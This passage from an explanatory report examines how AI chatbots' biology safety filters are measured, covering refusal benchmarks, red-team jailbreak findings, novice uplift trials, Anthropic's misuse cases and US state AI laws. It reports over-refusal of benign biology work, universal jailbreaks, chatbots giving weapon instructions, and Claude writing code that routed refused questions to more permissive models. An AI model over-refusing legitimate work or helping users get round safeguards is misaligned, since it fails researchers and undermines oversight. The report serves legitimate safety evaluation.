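Claude Opus got worse by this measure between versions 4.6 and 4.7. Going by the majority of five replies to each prompt, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression rather than a safety improvement. It was plainly a regression for someone designing medicines, but the test could not have detected a safety improvement. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7 could not refuse more of them, and the researchers did not test whether it had become harder to jailbreak.

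The four Claude models' refusals seem to have depended on the kind of task as well as the target. Even with harmless human proteins, the models refused about 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Nearly all the refusals cited a safety policy in similar wording, which suggests that most came from a filter around the model. Anthropic's later filter for Fable also blocked molecular design, so some of the refusals that RefusalBench counts as over-blocking may have been deliberate.

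The last column of the table shows how much J depends on which questions count as dangerous. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of the dual-use prompts but 96% of the openly harmful ones, so its J is one of the lower scores in the table when measured on the dual-use prompts and the second highest when measured on the openly harmful ones. That result would suit a company that wants to block only clear weapons work, but not one that wants to block dual-use research. GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42% of the dual-use prompts but only 11% of the openly harmful ones, which is hard to defend under any policy.

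Yes-or-no scoring also hides partial answers. The judges could label a reply as a full answer, a partial answer, an indirect refusal, a direct refusal or no real response. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers to 64% of the dual-use prompts, and yes-or-no scoring would count all of these as failures to refuse. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly answered at least a tenth of them. A partial answer could be a complete procedure with a warning at the top or a general explanation that leaves out everything an attacker needs. OpenAI trains its models to give the second kind. Weidener and colleagues did not examine how useful the partial answers were, so their results can't show which kind was more common.

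### BioTIER: experts draw the line

RefusalBench sorts its prompts by looking up the target in official lists, which is consistent but ignores what the user wants to do with the target. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) relied on expert judgement instead. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote 542 prompts, and a prompt went into the test only if reviewers reached consensus on it over three rounds.

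The experts put 398 prompts in a refuse set. Of these, 249 concern the narrow range of knowledge that the experts think could contribute to a catastrophe and want chatbots to withhold from practically everyone. The other 149 concern dual-use research, which they would withhold from the public but give to verified scientists, much as OpenAI and Anthropic try to do through trusted access. The remaining 144 prompts form a permit set that a chatbot should always answer. Sixty of them cover subjects close to the refused ones, such as the history of biological weapons programmes or how pathogens evolve. The other 84 cover ordinary biology, such as immunology and stem cells.

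Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at SecureBio, ran each prompt ten times on 52 models between April and July. Their rule for partial answers is simpler than RefusalBench's. They count a reply as an answer if it contains what the user asked for, even if it is incomplete or full of warnings, and as a refusal if it offers only general information.

On the refuse set, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 95.5% of the time, Grok 4.20 80.2%, GPT-5.5 67.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 45.5%. The highest rate among open-weight models was 47.1%, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, refused only 41.1% of the time, which fits Anthropic's policy of reserving its strongest protections for its most capable models. Only 10 of the 398 prompts drew consistent refusals from all 52 models.

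Even the four strictest Claude models answered between six and ten of the 12 prompts on one topic, which the researchers have kept anonymous. Most of the 52 models answered all 12. An average of 96% can therefore include a subject that the filter barely covers.

Over-blocking was much less common. Most models answered more than 98% of the permit set. The main exceptions were the strictest Claude models, with Sonnet 4.6 answering 76.3% and Opus 4.7 answering 78.7%. SecureBio's plain-language summary of the results, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, attributes the mistaken refusals to judgement calls on borderline questions rather than a blanket ban on biology.

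The detailed counts mostly support the claim that the mistakes cluster near the line. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 33 of the permit prompts, including 23 of the 60 borderline ones. That is 38% of the borderline prompts, compared with 12% of the ordinary ones. For Opus 4.7, the shares were 35% and 8%. A student who is refused on one ordinary biology question in eight would still find Sonnet 4.6 annoying. Sonnet also refused three of the six questions on protein engineering, which is not a borderline topic in BioTIER.

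### BioSecBench-Refusal: hazards in the attached files

A scientist may also want to use an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, such as opening files and running software. One refusal can stop the whole task. If each step of a ten-step analysis had a 5% chance of being blocked by mistake, independent of the other steps, the agent would finish only about 60% of the time.

In July, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) published the first results of their agent test in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. A team of 14 experts wrote 61 routine tasks, each based on published research, and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. In the fictional tasks, the written request looks ordinary, and the danger becomes clear only when the agent analyses an attached file, such as a protein sequence. The researchers gave every task three times to each of 16 combinations of a model and the software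 that lets it use tools.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often, which would give it a negative J. Combinations that refused more of the hazards generally also refused more of the routine tasks, with a correlation of 0.91 across the 16 combinations (the maximum is 1). The Claude Opus models refused the most on both sets.

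Most refusals came from the provider's own filter, which could block a request before the agent reasoned about it. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. A filter that reacts only to wording will block a legitimate task that mentions a toxin and let through a harmless-sounding request with a dangerous sequence attached.

The negative scores partly reflect how the experts wrote the tasks. They filled the routine tasks with words that might trigger a filter and kept such words out of the hazardous ones. The test is therefore useful for checking whether a filter relies on wording alone, but it is a poor guide to how often a filter would block a typical scientist's questions.

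Wintermute and colleagues hope that agents will do better if they can examine the biology first. They asked the agents to judge whether each task was safe instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%, an improvement of at most three tasks in 46.

### What the answers contain, and who judges them

None of these three tests measures whether an answer would help anyone. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to measuring this in August, in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*. They sent 631 requests for toxin-like proteins to 32 models, then used prediction software to check whether each protein in the replies looked biologically plausible and whether it was likely to be toxic.

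The models' refusal rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Twenty models refused fewer than 5% of the requests, and five refused more than 90%. The share of requests that produced a plausible protein with predicted toxicity ranged from 0% to 50.7% and had almost no correlation with the refusal rate. GPT-5.2 refused 42% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet both produced such a protein about 24% of the time. For some weaker models that refused nothing, the share was still close to zero because they wrote biological nonsense.

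In the study by Quan and colleagues, all five models that refused more than 90% of the requests produced a worrying protein at most 1.1% of the time. Refusing nearly everything therefore works, at least when nobody disguises the request, and the researchers go too far in concluding that the refusal rate fails to predict risk. A model's ability matters more than its willingness only in the middle of the range of refusal rates. The proteins are also only predictions. Nobody made or tested them, and the toxicity software labelled 57% of random sequences as toxic when the researchers ran it without the plausibility check.

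The main test included no harmless requests, so J can't be calculated for the 32 models. But the researchers also compared separate filters, using 300 harmless protein requests. Llama Guard 3, a version of Meta's general classifier, blocked about 84% of the toxin requests and 11% of the harmless ones, for a J of 0.73. A small classifier that the researchers built for this subject blocked 98.9% of the toxin requests and 1.0% of the harmless ones, for a J of 0.98. That score is impressive, but the researchers drew the classifier's training requests from the same protein database as the test requests. Telling harmful requests from harmless ones would be much harder with the mixed and half-explained questions that biologists really ask.

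The study's most useful result for other testers may be its check on how accurately different methods count refusals. Two people labelled 200 of the replies and agreed that 94 were refusals. A common shortcut, searching each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", missed 41 of the 94, mostly because the models had declined in less direct language. The true refusal rate in the sample was 47%. The keyword search would have given 28.5%, GPT-4o acting as a judge 43%, and a smaller model specially trained for the task 50%.

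A judge that misses refusals makes a filter seem to let more through than it does, and hides over-blocking. Keyword searches sometimes do better. Weidener and colleagues compared one with their panel of judges on 150 replies, and the two agreed on 146, perhaps because many refusals in their test used the same few templates.

Language models can fail as judges too. In a follow-up to RefusalBench, one of the three judges labelled 58% of its assigned replies as containing no real response, although many were long technical answers. When the researchers counted those labels as refusals, DeepSeek R1 without background instructions seemed to refuse 93% of the prompts. When they stopped counting them, the figure was 15%. They caught the error by reading some of the replies themselves.

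### Where the tests agree

In all four tests, models differed greatly in how often they refused identical questions. The strictest Claude models had the highest or nearly the highest refusal rates in every test. In the three tests that included harmless questions, they also refused far more of those than most rival models did. Where researchers could separate the filter's refusals from the model's own, as in BioSecBench-Refusal, the filter usually caused most of the refusals.

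A chatbot can become stricter without blocking many more legitimate questions. Between May and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals on BioTIER's refuse set rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on the permit set changed by at most about two percentage points. SecureBio attributes this to a new filter that Google had added around the model. Grok's results on RefusalBench also suggest that a model can refuse most dual-use prompts without refusing many benign ones.

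The tests give different over-blocking rates for the same model. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of RefusalBench's benign prompts but no more than about 2% of BioTIER's permit set. Opus 4.7 refused 77% and 21%, respectively. The same subtraction as before gives Opus 4.7 a J of about 0.74 on BioTIER and 0.23 on RefusalBench. Both groups tested these models in May, so later changes to the filters probably don't explain the gap.

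The two tests differ much more in their questions than in their dates. Every RefusalBench prompt is about computational protein design, and most ask for detailed practical help, while many of BioTIER's permit prompts are short and conceptual. RefusalBench is therefore more relevant to protein designers, and BioTIER to biology teachers. Neither test measures the over-blocking rate for biology in general, and averaging their results would not give that rate.

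### How much weight the scores can bear

The question sets are small. RefusalBench has 47 benign prompts, and the researchers give an error range of 70.8% to 81.6% for Opus 4.7's 76.6%. They calculated that range as if five replies to the same prompt were independent. If the model nearly always repeats its decision, the sample size is effectively 47, and the range widens to roughly 63% to 86%. The jump from Opus 4.6's 33% is still far too large to be chance, but Grok's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a J of 0.787 to 0.677, could well be due to chance. BioTIER has more prompts in total but only six for each permitted topic, so one unusual question can shift a topic's score by 17 percentage points.

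Experts also disagree about the labels. One of BioSecBench-Refusal's routine tasks is to design molecules that bind to a snake toxin, which is how scientists develop antivenoms. RefusalBench would put a toxin target in its dual-use tier, where a refusal improves a model's J. A model that refused this request would get credit on RefusalBench but be marked as over-blocking on BioSecBench-Refusal. BioTIER's refuse set includes some laboratory safety paperwork because it might help someone obtain restricted materials, though many honest biologists would expect a chatbot to help with this paperwork.

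Weidener and colleagues say that their test cannot establish whether refusals of borderline and dual-use prompts were justified, and that independent experts would have to judge. Wintermute and colleagues go further and argue that no single refusal profile is correct, since a public chatbot and a restricted platform for verified scientists should behave differently. A low score may therefore reflect a different policy on what to refuse rather than a faulty filter.

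The testers also have their own interests. RefusalBench comes from a company whose researchers had run into refusals in their own work, and several AI firms helped fund BioTIER. Marshall and colleagues say the funders had no part in the prompts or the analysis.

The tests mostly used APIs, so their results may not hold for the company's own app, which may have a different filter. Results also depend on how testers count fallbacks. If Fable passes a question to Opus and Opus answers it, a tester could count a block, because Fable didn't reply, or an answer, because the user got one. A test of a model without its classifiers measures only refusal training, so its results show little about what the public would see. SecureBio's comparison of two versions of GPT-6.2 Astra was partly a test of this kind.

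Developers who build on an API can also change the results through background instructions. Weidener and colleagues tried four sets of these on five models. Amazon's Nova Pro refused no prompts under three sets and 87% under the fourth, which told it to decline anything risky. The refusal rates of the two Claude models never moved by more than seven percentage points. Telling Sonnet 4.6 that the user was an accredited researcher made it refuse more of the benign prompts, 62% instead of 42%, so scientists can't count on stating their credentials to help.

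Finally, the scores go out of date quickly. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July, five to eight weeks after the first run, with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Refuse set, May | Refuse set, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini went from last to second, though its name and version number didn't change. None of the four tests covered Fable 5 or any GPT-6 model, so biologists can't use the scores to predict what those models will block. SecureBio runs a public tracker of BioTIER results and plans to update it as companies release new models, so it should be a better guide than any of the published papers.

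## Judging whether the filter prevents misuse

A filter could score perfectly on every refusal test and still prevent no attacks. Most test questions are plain requests, whereas an attacker would probably disguise theirs. A refusal also makes no difference if the answer would have been useless, or if the person can get the same help elsewhere, such as from another chatbot.

In an invented example, 100 people try to get a chatbot's help with a weapon, and the filter stops 80 of them. The answers would have been useful to only 20 of those 80, and 15 of the 20 can get equally good help from another model, so the filter keeps useful help from five people. If an improved filter stops 90 people and the other proportions stay the same, that number rises only to about six. If no other model could help, the original filter would keep useful help from all 20.

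### What expert attackers find

Red-teamers attack a system on behalf of its developer or a government so that the weaknesses they find can be fixed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the biology safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The later one took about 40 times as much expert effort to defeat. According to the UK government, the time needed rose from minutes to several hours.

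That is a large improvement, but several hours is not much for a group that has spent months planning an attack. The institute's experts also found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Some systems were much harder to jailbreak than others, usually because their developers had put more effort into defending them.

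A novice would presumably need far longer than these experts and might never succeed. But if an expert published a jailbreak, the novice could copy it, and safety would then depend on how quickly the company noticed and fixed the problem, which the institute's timings don't measure. The institute also counts any compliant answer as a success for the attacker, even if it is wrong or too technical for a beginner to use.

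In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Xander Davies, who leads an AISI red team, says the team shares its results with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. The team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, though it was seeking advice on hacking rather than biology.

AISI has also tested OpenAI's biology safeguards since May 2025, under an ongoing arrangement rather than as a check before each launch. The testers look for misuse as OpenAI's policies define it, so they can show whether OpenAI enforces its policies but not whether those policies prohibit the right things. Experts elsewhere may define misuse differently. GPT-5.6's safeguards had a recall of 94.8% in OpenAI's own test, but SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the flagship version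 refused only 66% of the prompts that SecureBio's experts considered high-risk. OpenAI may intend the model to answer some of the rest.

A bug bounty pays outsiders to look for weaknesses. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000 and made the program permanent and private, according to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the announcement gives no results. Anthropic, by contrast, published how many people took part in its 2025 contest, roughly how long they spent and how far they got. Without such figures, an unclaimed reward could mean that the filter is strong or that hardly anyone tried.

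Companies also automate attacks on their own models. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against attacking models that change their approach after each reply, and it counted a defence as successful only if Astra withstood every attempt. This standard is demanding because a model that resists 99% of attempts, each independent of the others, has only about a 37% chance of resisting all 100 of 100 attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, but OpenAI ran these tests without its production classifiers, which an attacker using the public product would also have to get past.

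### The New York Times transcripts

In April 2026, scientists showed The New York Times conversations in which chatbots had given them instructions for obtaining, making and using biological weapons. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* describes exchanges with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt considered some of the other exchanges too dangerous to share. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said he had a similar conversation in the summer of 2025 while testing an AI company's product before its release.

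The companies replied that their safeguards were improving and that the chatbots did not provide enough information to cause real-world harm, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

The transcripts show that chatbots sometimes give answers that alarm experts, but not how often, because nobody counted the conversations in which the chatbot refused. Relman's conversation also took place before the chatbot was released, when the company could still add protections. The people asking were experts, who know what to ask next and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so the companies could be right that the same text would not help a beginner much. The best way to find out is to give beginners a chatbot and see what they can do with it.

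### Trials at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of hard biology problems that people can solve at a computer. The novices worked either with the internet alone or with the internet and leading chatbots of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of Claude. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, switching between the two conditions from task to task. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks, usually one each, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

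Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with chatbots (over 17%) as with the internet alone (about 5%), which is a big difference. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure seems to be an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in each group.

The table compares some of these results with those of a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

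| Trial | Task | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Virology troubleshooting questions | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Questions on human pathogens | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Virology design task, key paper supplied | 53.4% | 58.2% |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells in a laboratory | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Hong and colleagues | Completing the three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

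On three of the four question sets that experts had also answered, novices with chatbots outscored experts without them. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices may have had longer. Chatbots working alone often outscored the novices who used them. On a set of molecular biology questions, for example, a chatbot alone scored 49.2%, while novices with chatbots scored 25.3%. Someone better at using chatbots might therefore gain more than these novices did.

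The trial is good evidence that chatbots help novices with difficult biology questions, although many of the question-and-answer results come from just ten people. It can't show that the novices could have made anything, because they did no laboratory work.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with chatbots gave no sign of having trouble getting past safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards do little to reduce dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong, because answering an exam question is not the same as asking for help with a weapon. The figure is also poor evidence about the filters of late 2026, because only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first Claude model with Anthropic's strong biology classifiers.

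They also suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter attackers better than refusals, since attackers who are refused know to look elsewhere. But most of the questions a biology filter flags are probably harmless, so the wrong answers would mostly mislead students and scientists.

### Trials in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use chatbots as well as the internet. Participants received training only in safety and how to use a chatbot, and had to work out which materials they needed.

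The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did, as did five of the 76 without. Nine successes are too few for a firm conclusion. The confidence interval for the success rate with chatbots ranges from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate.

Chatbots seemed to help more with parts of the work. People who had them grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that chatbots would multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

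The chatbots in this trial ran without safety classifiers, so the results indicate roughly how much help a classifier could have withheld from novices like these in mid-2025. The chatbots gave them some help in getting started but little beyond that.

Test scores had suggested a larger effect. A co-author's post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that AI may help people substantially more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This makes sense, because a beginner still needs practice to carry out a technique that a chatbot has explained.

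Other laboratory trials have been much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless peptide. Hong and colleagues list it among the pilot studies with ten participants or fewer. Such studies are useful for learning how to run a trial but can't reliably detect a modest effect.

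The models have also improved a great deal since the trial. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% by itself on a virology troubleshooting test from SecureBio, where experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI treats Astra as High for biological risk as a precaution, but says further laboratory trials might change its conclusion. Hong and colleagues finished their experiments in August 2025 and published in February 2026. At that pace, companies will usually have replaced the models a trial tested by the time its results are published.

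None of these trials gave trained biologists a chatbot in a laboratory. SecureBio's own scientists judged that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusal training or filters gave "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks, although it still needed human judgement. Their assessment is an informed opinion about the model's answers, and nobody compared the scientists' work with and without the model.

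### Getting the same help elsewhere

Published papers are an alternative to a chatbot, but access to them is clearly not enough for most beginners. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices without chatbots had the whole internet and still got only about 5% of the answers right. In the virology design task, every participant received the key paper, and those with chatbots did no better than those without. This is weak evidence, because some participants' instructions were incomplete and some models refused to help. But it suggests that chatbots are useful partly because they help people find the right source, which would matter less to a trained virologist.

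Rival chatbots are easier to use than papers. The participants in that trial could switch between models from several companies, as anyone can at home. If someone is willing to switch, the strictest filter matters less than the loosest filter on a model of similar ability. The refusal tests of 2026 found enormous differences between companies.

Open-weight models are even harder to control. According to Transformer, AISI calls them "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse" and has seen less progress in defending them. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so by late 2026 they have presumably overtaken the mid-2025 chatbots in these trials. If so, no company's filter can stop people from using an open model to get the help that Zhang and colleagues measured.

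Open models may catch up faster by copying closed ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses several Chinese AI companies of secretly training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic says its research found that such training can help a model gain dangerous biological abilities even when the answers contain little biology, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this, but the concern is reasonable because a model that reasons better in general will probably reason better about biology too.

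A developer can also compare its model with a rival's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small exercise that the AI company Reflection ran before releasing its model Beam. The exercise, which involved no laboratory work, tested whether Beam gave novices more help than Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus.

The sample was small and included a significant outlier, so Reflection concluded only that neither model gives novices material help. The exercise can't support that conclusion, because it compared the chatbots with each other rather than with a search engine. At most, it can show whether releasing Beam would add to the help that Kimi K3 already offers. But if every developer judges its releases this way, the first company to release a model with weak protections lowers the standard for the rest.

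### Anthropic's five cases

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries. The users appeared to be working scientists, and they or their suppliers had evaded the controls that block access to Claude in certain regions.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to alter the chikungunya virus at a military research institute, in ways that could make it more dangerous. The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, but Anthropic was worried enough to investigate further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to US chatbots. The developers had set up the platform to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude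 refused.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network behind them, and informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research had also continued, and Claude helped edit documents from it.

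In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu viruses and how they adapt to mammals. Anthropic does not say what drew its attention to this person. Its filters block such work on stronger models, so all the exchanges took place on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was limited and mostly clerical. The research plan was at an early stage, but the researcher's group probably had samples of the viruses.

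The third case involved an account that resold access to more than a dozen customers. Anthropic traced its logins to internet addresses also used by a group of accounts it had already banned. In about an hour, one customer used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The filter allowed this because the work was dual-use and explicitly aimed at weakening a virus.

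The last two cases concerned toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher catalogued molecules from animal venoms and built software to improve them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the identities of some vague in progress reports. The filter let most of this through. Anthropic banned the accounts in May for breaking its regional rules.

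Anthropic says it could not establish that any of these people intended harm. Every project had a plausible peaceful purpose. A scientist may be vague in a report to hide a weapon or to protect an unpublished discovery. Researchers in a secret weapons programme may not even know its aim. According to Anthropic, most scientists in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme did not. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not present the cases as evidence that Claude has brought an attack closer.

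### What this means for filters aimed at novices

Anthropic says it designed the classifier used in these cases to keep novices from getting help with known weapons. None of the five users seems to have been a novice. In the two toxin cases, the classifier worked as designed, but Anthropic was still worried about the result.

The filter confined the bird flu researcher to weak models, and a block on the chikungunya application led Anthropic to a network of hidden users. But the filter is not known to have stopped any research in either case, and the chikungunya team could turn to another company's model.

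Fable's much stricter filter might not have changed the result in the orthopoxvirus case. Opus 5 drafted the application in that case, and it was also the model that answered the biology questions Fable blocked. If the customer had used Fable, the filter would presumably have passed the request to Opus 5.

Anthropic could make the filter on its Opus models strict enough to stop all five projects, but the filter would then also block people developing painkillers from venom. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, with filters for the most dangerous content and enough stored data to detect misuse. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a former US assistant secretary of defence, also calls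 for limiting such tools to trusted researchers.

That seems right for the strongest models, but vetting would not be easy. Several of these users had the credentials or institutional backing that a trusted access programme looks for. Anthropic banned the toxin researchers because of their location, not their biology, so a scientist doing the same work in a permitted country would not have broken that rule. It is also uncertain how much harm is at stake. None of the novice trials measured the kind of help a virologist gets from saving a few days on a grant application, and that help may matter very little or add up over years of research.

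## Checking what outside rules already require

None of the main US or European rules in force in December 2026 lists the biology questions a chatbot must refuse. But the filters aren't purely voluntary, because some of these rules let a government fine a company that breaks its own published safety policy. How strict a rule is depends on whether it requires a biology filter at all, who decides what the filter blocks, who checks the filter, and what happens if it fails.

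A law can require a company to follow its own safety rules or to meet a standard set by someone else. Suppose company A promises to stop 99% of dangerous requests but stops 95%, while company B promises only "reasonable safeguards" and stops 60%. If the law enforces each company's own promises, A breaks it and B probably doesn't, although B's chatbot is far more dangerous. If the law instead requires every company to stop at least 90%, only B breaks it.

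### California's SB 53

California passed the first US law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter version, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies in full to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google presumably all qualify. A company that passes the computing threshold but earns less has lighter duties.

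A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and applies safeguards against catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon is one way a model could do this. The framework must therefore cover biological weapons, but the law doesn't mention classifiers or refusals, so a framework that relied on refusal training alone might satisfy it.

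SB 53 excludes information that is already public in much the same form, which is close to the idea of uplift. But the public source can't be a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model behind a chatbot. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer because a rival's chatbot gives the same one, so Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 wouldn't be a defence under SB 53.

Once a company publishes its framework, the promises in it become enforceable. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the company releases a model rated High, so California could penalise OpenAI for releasing one without them. The law does much less to restrict which questions a company's chatbot can answer. When Anthropic let Fable 5 answer more biology questions in August, it probably didn't need to change its framework, which sets a minimum strength for the protections but doesn't list questions.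 A company can also lower its own minimum if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and SB 53 sets no standard for the justification.

California does not test the filter. For each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, but it does not have to use any. It may also black out details to protect trade secrets or public safety. The state relies instead on a ban on materially misleading statements and on employees who work on these risks, who can tell the state's attorney general about a violation or a serious danger to the public. The company may not punish them for doing so.

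A filter can fail badly without anyone having to tell the state. For biology, the main incident a company must report is harm that has actually resulted from a catastrophic risk. A universal jailbreak found by a tester would not count, and neither would dangerous help that the recipient never used. The company has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours when it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

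The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers cut this from $10 million and narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause real harm. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a larger company, the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably matter more than the money.

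SB 53 does not limit over-blocking. In the July study, Fable's launch filter blocked nearly every question about diagnosing rare diseases, and a company can keep such a filter indefinitely without breaking this law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amended law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

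The amendments brought the law close to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they introduced the same $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The central duty is also nearly identical. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a large developer must write, publish and comply with its own framework. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's wording may produce more informative documents, but the company still decides what to promise in them.

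MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours but drops an earlier requirement for outside audits. The bigger difference from California may be that New York has a regulator with power to write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the rulemaking and enforcement authority of the state's Department of Financial Services as broad. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the department has opened registration for large developers, who must sign up by 1 January, and that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. It's too early to tell whether the department will ask for anything specific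 on biology.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same maximum penalties as New York's. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit every year. The audits don't start until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

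An auditor could catch a company that promised a biology classifier but left it switched off for some customers, which outsiders might not otherwise notice. But the audit only checks whether the company kept its promises, so a company that promised very little could pass easily.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, defends this approach as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Fable's history supports that view to some extent. If a legislature had copied the launch filter's rules into law in June, it would have banned chatbots from helping with school biology, and Anthropic had abandoned those rules by August. This is a good reason for lawmakers not to write lists of forbidden questions, but a weaker reason for letting the company decide how many dangerous requests it may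 miss.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

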